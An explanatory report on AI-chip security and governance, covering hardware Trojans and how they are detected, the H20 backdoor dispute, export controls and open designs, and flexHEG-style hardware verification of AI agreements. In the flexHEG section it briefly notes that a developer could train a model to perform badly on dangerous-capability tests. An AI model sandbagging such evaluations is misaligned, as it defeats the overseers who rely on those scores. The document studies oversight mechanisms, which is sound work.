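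Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but have identical vias, and one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. The researchers expect more such pairs at finer processes, though they studied only one 28-nanometre library.

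A designer can defend against this by telling the layout software not to use any cell that has a lookalike. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. Avoiding the nine cell types in the five pairs increased the size of the 28-nanometre Ibex design by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. More advanced microscopy can also distinguish some lookalikes by showing how the manufacturer treated the silicon, but using it across a whole chip is expensive.

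Size is a bigger obstacle for accelerators. The imaged area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 covers about 800. At the same rate, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph an H100. It would probably take even longer because the H100's circuits are much finer. Using many microscopes at once would be faster, but few buyers could afford it.

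Because the inspection destroys the chip, buyers can check only a sample. If the attacker changed the masks, one chip is enough, since every chip made from them would have the same Trojan. But if the attacker replaced 1% of a large shipment, a buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At $30,000 each, a low price for Nvidia's B200, the chips alone would cost $9 million.

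### Checking chips without destroying them

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an inspector can look through the back of a chip with a suitable camera. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang developed a version of this technique called IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ). It shows roughly where the transistors are, but not individual transistors or the wiring above them. It also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some protective coatings.

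IRIS, an infrared inspection method, is best at finding Trojans that need extra circuits. Many Trojans would need a circuit to recognise the secret value that activates them. According to Flashbots, recognising one 64-bit value takes more than 100 logic gates, which may be enough for IRIS to detect. The change to Ibex alters two existing cells and adds none, so IRIS would probably miss it.

The newest manufacturing processes may make infrared inspection harder. Intel's 18A, for example, supplies power through metal wiring on the back of the chip, and infrared can't pass through metal.

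Electrical tests work best against a Trojan that is always active. The altered Ibex core would fail a test of whether an ordinary program can read protected memory. A dormant Trojan is much harder to trigger by chance. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Measuring the chip's power use may reveal extra circuits, but the signal from a few hundred transistors is very faint on a chip with tens of billions.

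Infrared and electrical tests complement each other to some extent, because a Trojan with a secret trigger needs more circuitry than one that is always on. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests for important chips but don't think they can replace physical inspection. They also advise designers to sign their layout files so a foundry can tell whether anyone changed them in transit.

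### What can mathematical proofs add?

Tests can reveal flaws in a chip design but can't show that none remain. Formal verification uses mathematical proofs and can show that a particular kind of flaw is absent. A small program checks each step of the proof, so readers don't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. The original proof for seL4, a small open-source operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write many of the steps, which makes proofs feasible for smaller teams, though engineers still have to decide what to prove.

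Engineers could prove that a root of trust's firmware has certain properties, such as never accepting an update without a valid signature. But these proofs normally assume that the processor works as specified. On a chip with the GhostWrite flaw, another program could overwrite the firmware's memory, so even correct code would not be safe.

An engineer could try to prove from a chip's RTL, the code that describes its circuits, that an ordinary program can never write outside its own memory. That proof would have failed on the C910 processor's complete RTL, exposing the GhostWrite vulnerability. The same proof might have succeeded on the published RTL, because it left out the vector unit, which contains the flaw.

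Circuits are hard to analyse because the number of possible states doubles with every bit they store. A block that stores 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers get around this by proving facts about small blocks and combining those proofs. An accelerator's systolic array suits this approach because it repeats one simple unit thousands of times.

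A proof covers only the properties specified for it. Engineers could prove that a circuit implements Dual_EC_DRBG exactly, and the suspected backdoor would still be there. Caliptra's 2026 flaw involved memory that another controller could change, so a proof about Caliptra's code alone could easily have left it undetected.

Many vendors of closed chips also use formal verification. With an open design, outsiders can rerun the proofs and add properties that matter to them. These proofs don't cover cells that someone swaps after the engineers finish the RTL, whether the design is open or closed.

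### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would create a weakness hackers could exploit.

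Chinese buyers had no good way to check who was right. They couldn't read the H20's RTL or the source code of all its firmware. They could have imaged a chip with an electron microscope, but they had no layout to compare the images with. Nvidia couldn't easily clear itself either, because no ordinary test can prove that a closed chip lacks a hidden function.

Publishing the RTL would have let Chinese engineers look for a tracking or shutdown circuit, but it would not have ruled out a remote shutdown in the firmware, which can reach every part of an Nvidia GPU and which Nvidia can update after the sale. To check for that, the buyers would also have needed the firmware's source code and proof that the chip was running it. A root of trust such as Caliptra can report which firmware a chip has loaded, but a buyer who suspects the manufacturer has little reason to believe a report signed with a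 key that the manufacturer installed.

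## Would open designs weaken export controls and other limits on computing power?

Publishing accelerator designs probably wouldn't weaken export controls much today, because Chinese companies already have designs. They are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their factories can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC's. An open design would help them more if those factories improved, or if older chips turned out to be good enough for most AI work.

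### Why concentration helps regulators

The market concentration that worries competition authorities also makes AI easier to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument. Of the three things an AI developer needs, data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power comes from physical machines. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and regulators can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. A few companies also control the main steps in making the chips, so a government can influence most of the supply by regulating them.

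Researchers call this approach compute governance. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, keep an international register of AI chips, or cap the speed of the links between chips so that nobody could join too many together. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas, if any, would be wise.

Open designs would affect some of these limits more than others. If ten new companies began selling accelerators based on published RTL, and TSMC made all of them, a regulator that worked through chip designers would have ten more companies to supervise, but one that worked through TSMC would not. Limits built into the chip, such as a location check or a cap on link speed, would be the most vulnerable, because anyone with the RTL could remove them before manufacture.

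Relying on so few suppliers is also risky. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off almost every developer's chip supply at once. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Open RTL would make it only somewhat easier to move production elsewhere, because engineers would still have to redo the layout.

Concentration also gives companies and governments power over other people's access to chips. A government that can stop a reckless developer can use the same power as a bargaining tool. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States told makers of chip-design software in 2025 that they needed a licence to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms. Sastry and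 colleagues list concentration of power as a risk of compute governance. They suggest excluding small-scale computing from controls and using controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

Countries that lose access to chips also have a reason to build their own supply. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, because Nvidia's official exports paused after the United States tightened its rules on the H20. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests that Chinese developers could become so used to domestic software that Nvidia would struggle to return even if the controls ended. But China adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the main US controls, so the controls have probably sped up efforts that were already under way.

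### What the US rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts much of what Chinese companies need to make their own, including manufacturing equipment and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging equipment. US citizens and companies may not service certain chip-making machines in China. Some rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, whose suppliers need a licence.

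The main measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8 = 15,800. The B300 can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives 54,000. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B300 fails both tests, so China can't buy it. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and an American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment.

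The export-control test applies to the finished chip, so a company can't avoid it by starting from open RTL. Today's fully open designs are far too slow for this to matter. At its prompt-processing speed, openTPU would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.

Thresholds also encourage designers to make chips that fall just below them. After the first controls, Nvidia cut the link speed of its flagship chips from 600 to 400 GB a second and sold the slower versions in China until BIS changed the rules. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of these slower chips for its language model.

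The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a larger gap in November 2026. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, as Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US companies can avoid this second requirement by reporting on their chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the result as much closer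 scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres.

Foundries outside China already have to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they have evidence to the contrary. Another part of the November rule, which matters more for open designs, gives designers in China and in other countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese company that sent a downloaded open accelerator design to TSMC would face the same obstacle as one that had designed its own.

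### Why the rules leave out published designs

Under eCFR's *Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export rules once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Design files such as RTL should normally qualify if they are on a public website under an open licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, which covers much university work on chips. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that these provisions place most open-source technology outside the rules.

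This exemption applies to published files, not to chips made from them. An American engineer who privately helped a company on the Entity List adapt an open accelerator could still need a licence, because private advice isn't published. The layout for an advanced process would usually stay confidential, so the exemption wouldn't cover it either.

Commerce could also narrow the exemption. It already excludes some encryption software and the files that let a machine produce gun parts, so Commerce could conceivably exclude the RTL of powerful accelerators too. That change would probably face a legal challenge, because a US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It also wouldn't affect copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

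### The dispute over RISC-V

In October 2023 several American lawmakers sought to limit China's use of RISC-V, which is an open instruction set rather than a full chip design. They called for restrictions on US companies' work with it, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted Americans to obtain a licence before working with any Chinese organisation on RISC-V. An executive at SiFive, an American company that designs RISC-V processors, said this "would be like banning us from working on the internet". Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer and former Commerce official, said that governments rarely regulate open discussion of technology but that doing so wasn't impossible.

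The following month, 18 lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary for a licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023). They noted that China had reportedly accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and that Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, was reportedly working with RISC-V. They also wanted the United States and its allies to keep collaborating openly while preventing China from benefiting. These two goals seem hard to reconcile, since anyone can download an open specification.

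CSET questioned whether RISC-V posed much of a threat to the existing controls, since they mainly cover AI chips, which typically have their own instruction sets. RISC-V could matter more in future, because BIS doesn't plan to raise its performance thresholds and ordinary processors may eventually exceed them. A free instruction set would then help Chinese companies design their own replacements for processors they could no longer buy.

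Even so, CSET argued that restrictions could backfire. BIS can't stop a Swiss organisation from publishing a standard, so its only clear option is to limit what Americans contribute. China would probably continue without them and gain more influence over the standard. In 2019, controls on Huawei similarly drove American companies out of telecoms standards bodies, and BIS had to create an exception to let them return. American start-ups might also move abroad to keep working on RISC-V. CSET recommended that the government support American work on RISC-V instead.

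The Commerce Department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the national security implications of China's work on RISC-V, according to Slashdot's *America's Commerce Department is Reviewing China's Use of RISC-V Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V* adds that the department wanted to avoid harming American companies in international groups that work on the technology.

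In 2023, Senator Mark Warner said that export law wasn't equipped for open-source technology and needed "a dramatic paradigm shift". On 30 September 2025, he made a narrower proposal in a letter focused on who governs open projects (Warner, 2025). Chinese companies, including Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, both on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board. Warner wanted BIS to keep most open-source technology outside the rules (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances*, 2025).

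Warner suggested that BIS use its "deemed export" authority, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American company might then need a licence to contribute to a project that Huawei helps to govern. The requirement would target a real source of Chinese influence, but the export rules exempt published contributions. Unless BIS changed that exemption, it would mainly affect private discussions and unfinished drafts. It could also push American engineers out of the groups that write the standard, the outcome CSET warned about.

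An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) argued that Chinese firms can turn to RISC-V when the United States cuts off advanced chips. But a company that loses access to Nvidia's GPUs would still have to design an accelerator and find a factory to make it.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have prioritised RISC-V in 2026. Its January and November rules dealt mainly with chip sales, data centres and foundries, and none of their main changes concerned RISC-V.

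### What China has opened

Chinese companies can adopt RISC-V without a licence from Arm or Intel, which a foreign government could block. Chinese officials have been open about why they favour it, and Ni Guangnan, a prominent member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has linked it to "technological self-reliance". In 2023 a Chinese industry association set up a RISC-V committee whose members included Huawei's chip subsidiary and a military university. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the government was preparing guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips nationwide.

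Some Chinese organisations have published circuit designs as well. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has released the RTL of XiangShan, a fast RISC-V processor, and Alibaba's T-Head has released parts of several cores. These are general-purpose processors, while the designs of China's leading AI accelerators, Huawei's Ascend chips, remain closed.

Huawei has opened some of the software for its Ascend chips. In August 2025 it announced that it would make CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, open source. The next month it said it planned to publish most of the code by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, it would publish only the interfaces, which let other programs use the software without showing how it works. The code released so far includes kernel libraries and software that chips use to exchange data. Developers can use it to tune important operations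 for Ascend chips, but not to make the chips.

Opening CANN could still help Huawei catch up. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but thinks it could become competitive. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report CANN's faults, and many already share their own code. If this works, it will improve the software for Huawei's closed chips, which could leave Chinese developers as dependent on Huawei as others are on Nvidia.

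### What does a sanctioned developer lack?

To build a competitive accelerator, a Chinese company needs much more than a circuit design.

| Need | What China has | Would an open design provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Huawei's Ascend chips and several rivals | Yes, but China needs this least |
| Design software | Heavy use of American tools, which the US briefly restricted in 2025 | No |
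| Foundry | SMIC, with about half TSMC's transistor density | No |
| HBM | A small but growing domestic supply | No |
| Packaging | Domestic firms with limited access to foreign equipment | No |
| Software | CANN, which is less mature than CUDA | Only if it came with an open software stack |

Huawei's behaviour suggests that manufacturing is scarcer than design. Huawei designed its Ascend processors but used other design companies as intermediaries to get them made at TSMC, despite US rules against this. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found that its most important parts came from foreign factories, with processor silicon from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

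SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that a large share of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were faulty, particularly big ones such as Huawei's accelerators. Huawei has since switched to smaller pieces of silicon, probably to reduce how many it has to discard.

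Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators that year:

- 750,000 will use a slower type of memory instead of HBM.
- 430,000 will use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers in 2025.
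- 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 will use more recently smuggled HBM.

These chips will provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year is likely to be around 23 million, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of that. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is only 6%.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would be much lower. Epoch AI attributes the resulting gap with Nvidia to two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028 the two factors should be about 11 and 9, for a gap of roughly 100 times.

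An open design could reduce only the part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia that depends on the chip. If a design published in 2028 doubled the computing power Huawei got from each gigabyte of memory, Huawei's output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to 2%. Even a doubling is a generous assumption, because much of Nvidia's advantage comes from TSMC's denser transistors. Extra computing power would also do little to speed up text generation, because memory bandwidth usually limits it.

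China has ended up with only about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022, including chips it made itself, compared with about 72% for the United States, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips, estimated at 660,000 H100-equivalents, may have provided about a third of China's total by the end of 2025, although that estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of more than two.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or a little more than one day of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output. The Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion and should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

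### What could make open designs matter more?

Open designs would weaken export controls most if Chinese factories improved. As memory becomes less scarce, the performance of each chip will limit Huawei more, and good designs will be worth more. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but it would be enough to build many large data centres. Huawei also plans to stack layers of transistors from 2030 to compensate for SMIC's older processes. Chinese factories could then make competitive chips from a good open design, though Huawei's engineers might not need one.

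Developers may also find that older chips are good enough for most work. Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses slower memory because it is designed for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating answers. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT version. Designing chips for particular tasks can thus stretch a limited supply of memory, and an open design that did this well could help smaller Chinese companies that lack Huawei's experience.

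TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips to run its models, but not to train them. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Horinger has now. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait.

A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily produce worse models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. However, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the world within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

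Open designs might be more useful to a sanctioned country that has no company like Huawei. Such a country could skip years of design work, but it would still need a foundry. If its own factories could make only old, slow chips, an open design might give it an accelerator for cameras or drones, but not the means to train a leading language model. Sastry and colleagues accept that limits on computing power do little to prevent dangerous uses of small, specialised models like the ones such an accelerator would run.

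The US government's decisions about chip sales matter far more for China than open designs do. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The White House argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to build their own. Khawam reports that the January rule would allow sales of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The US and Chinese governments have since held up purchases. A House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such sales. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce until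 at least 2028.

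## Can open hardware help rivals verify an AI agreement?

Open hardware could help rival states verify an AI agreement because both sides could inspect the device that does the checking. The most detailed proposal, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would seal each AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant case with an open processor that certifies what the accelerator has done. Nobody has yet built a version that could withstand a determined government. Checks on a chip's location are simpler and much closer to use. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that could require them on exported chips.

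### The missing inspector

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. American inspectors could count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but to learn what the chips were doing, they would need to see code and records that reveal how the developer builds its models. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem in American data centres. China also has no reason to believe usage figures from Nvidia chips, because it can't inspect their design.

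Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that states won't accept strict limits without assurance that their competitors accept them too, but the openness needed for that assurance could expose national secrets and help rivals catch up. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether each side had complied, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trusted.

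FlexHEG is an attempt to do the inspector's job in hardware. It is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function built into AI hardware to support a rule. David Dalrymple, a co-author of the FlexHEG study, developed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

### How flexHEG would work

The enclosure would contain the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, which is a general-purpose processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor would hold a private key, a secret number it can use to sign statements. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that a signed statement came from that device and hasn't been changed.

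A check on the 10²⁶ limit might go like this:

1. The developer sends a training job to thousands of accelerators through their guarantee processors.
2. Each guarantee processor records how much computing its accelerator does for the job.
3. The guarantee processors exchange these records in encrypted, signed messages and add them up.
4. They produce a signed statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The statement reveals neither the exact total nor anything about the model's design.
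5. The other state checks the signature.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends an "interlock" for the strongest guarantees. An interlock forces the accelerator's data to pass through the guarantee processor, so the other state doesn't have to trust anything the accelerator reports about itself. A third party might be able to build one without the chip designer's help by modifying the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines.

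Nvidia and Huawei could therefore keep their accelerators' RTL secret while each side's engineers examined the guarantee processor and the enclosure around each chip.

Even limited information could be useful. At their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would need at least 58 days to do 10²⁶ operations. If their guarantee processors show that they were used on a model for only 30 days, the developer used at most about half the limit, whatever the accelerators were calculating.

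The owner can also show that no secret training run took place by accounting for nearly all of the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours. If declared jobs account for 700,000 of those, the remaining 20,000 would allow about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seven-hundredth of the limit. This method works only for chips that the other side knows about.

Claims about what a model can do are harder to verify than claims about computing power. A flexHEG device could run a standard test and sign the score without revealing the model. But a developer could train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues say preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

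Signed statements let the other side find out about a violation and respond, but they don't prevent one. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs that don't include safety tests. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or updates could need approval from a group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update about every three months, or their guarantee processors would disable the accelerators.

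Promises about future work require a stronger enclosure than statements about past work. To verify past work, it may be enough that opening the case leaves visible signs, because a state that tampered with many devices would probably get caught. But a state could also openly break a promise about future work and remove the guarantee processors, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently when someone tried to open it. In both cases, the enclosure would erase the private key so that nobody could use it to sign false statements.

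### Why the safeguard has to be open

Neither China nor the United States would believe a statement signed by a device that the other country's engineers had designed in secret. A hidden function could copy a model's weights to a foreign government or certify a training run that broke the rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that outsiders can audit the whole flexHEG system and check that it works as expected, and that it contain no deliberate weaknesses or backdoors for surveillance or control.

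Secrecy would protect the system less than it protects an ordinary security chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that the main attackers would be the states in the agreement, which would know how the safeguards worked anyway, so publishing the details mostly helps independent experts look for mistakes. Aarne and Petrie would also publish the procedures for overseeing the factories and pay people who found flaws in those procedures.

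They see three ways to reach a design that rivals could trust. The quickest is to examine and adapt an existing one. Commercial security modules are poor candidates, because companies rush them to market, tie them closely to their other proprietary circuits and don't usually design them to resist governments. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are better starting points. But a very suspicious state might still fear a weakness too subtle for reviewers to spot, like the one in the Dual_EC_DRBG standard.

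Rivals could instead design the device together from scratch, justifying each choice to one another. This would probably take longer, and would require them to cooperate closely on security technology.

If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own version of the guarantee processor. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs weren't colluding. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

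Duplicate parts add to the cost. Aarne and Petrie give the example of the overhead rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they don't think would rule out the idea. On a $30,000 accelerator, the safeguard would cost $3,000 instead of $1,500, so a buyer of 100,000 accelerators would pay an extra $150 million. As a rough guide, they suggest developers might accept an extra 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. By that standard, a 10% overhead would be realistic only if governments were strongly committed to the agreement.

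Locking an accelerator whenever its two guarantee processors produce different outputs would also make it less reliable, because a fault in either processor could stop the chip. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, so even rare false alarms would be a nuisance.

### From a trusted design to a trusted device

Engineers can check logic more easily than physical defences. Each state can run its own simulations and mathematical proofs on the guarantee processor's RTL, but it has no comparable way to check a tamper-resistant enclosure. The enclosure's strength depends on its materials, its sensors and the attacker's skill, and one that passes every known test may still fail against a new method of attack. Aarne and Petrie expect existing firmware and chip logic to need relatively little adaptation, but think the enclosure may need a new joint design.

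Even if the design were perfect, a factory could add a Trojan during manufacture that wouldn't appear in the published RTL. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production on site and that a separate organisation test every guarantee processor. Processors would be assigned to testing laboratories at random, and finished devices to customers at random, so a corrupt factory couldn't direct altered devices to a chosen buyer.

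Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more thoroughly, and would image some of these in detail. At that rate, if n devices have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

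This sample would protect well against a state trying to secretly train a large model, which takes thousands of chips. It would offer almost no protection against a spy trying to copy a finished model, since one compromised device may be enough for that, as Aarne and Petrie note. The percentages also hold only if inspectors recognise an altered device when they test it.

Oversight would have to continue after the sale. Aarne and Petrie want an international register of flexHEG devices, with random visits to confirm that each one is where its owner says it is and shows no signs of tampering. Accelerators without the safeguard would need some supervision too, including the millions that customers already own. Chip makers' records and export paperwork could help states find most of them in a census, and engineers might retrofit some. But a census couldn't prove that no government had a secret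 data centre, so states would also rely on their intelligence agencies, as they do to monitor nuclear agreements.

Open hardware would reduce how much inspectors need to see. They would still have to watch factories and count devices, but they wouldn't have to read anyone's training code.

### Simpler mechanisms

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

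distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. Real networks carry signals slower than light, which can make a compliant chip look too far away, but a smuggler can't make a distant chip look closer by relaying its messages. The check assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip.

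*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could sign the chip's replies to them. A location check could show that a chip had probably not left Malaysia for China, but not what the chip was doing.

An operating licence gives its issuer more control. The chip needs a signed permit that expires after a set time or amount of use, and the chip slows down or stops if the permit isn't renewed. One design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In another scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal speed. The basic idea isn't new,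 since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But a state trying to defeat a licence would be much more capable than an ordinary customer.

Ansari reviewed the published research on 20 mechanisms and rated how ready each was in April 2026. These are some of the ratings:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
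| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research and development |
| Licences built on existing security features | Near-term |
| Licences that could resist a government | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG claims about computing use | Needs research and development |
| Remote disablement | Needs research and development, politically speculative |
| Training runs that several states must approve | Speculative |

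The mechanisms a treaty most needs are among the least mature. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs more engineering but no scientific breakthrough, while "needs research and development" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari relied on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a company could have made more progress privately.

In 2025, FlexHEG set a more optimistic target of large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks out of reach for any safeguard a government would trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the safeguard into new accelerators and waiting for them to displace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari quotes an estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for similar on-chip mechanisms. On these estimates, if chip companies began work at the start of 2027, most leading AI developers would be using protected chips between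 late 2030 and early 2035.

Retrofitting could be faster because it doesn't depend on a new generation of accelerators, but an add-on is easier to separate from the chip. Firmware updates would be faster still, but rivals would have to trust a closed chip to run the new firmware correctly. Ansari adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much an interlock would slow an accelerator by handling all its traffic.

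Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need an enclosure that nobody can open. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras that make cheating likely to be noticed, and the same standard could work for AI chips. That standard is reasonable for limits on large training runs, which need many devices, but less reassuring for protecting a model from theft.

### The US Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act deals with smuggling rather than treaties. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

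The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The office expects the work to require the equivalent of ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

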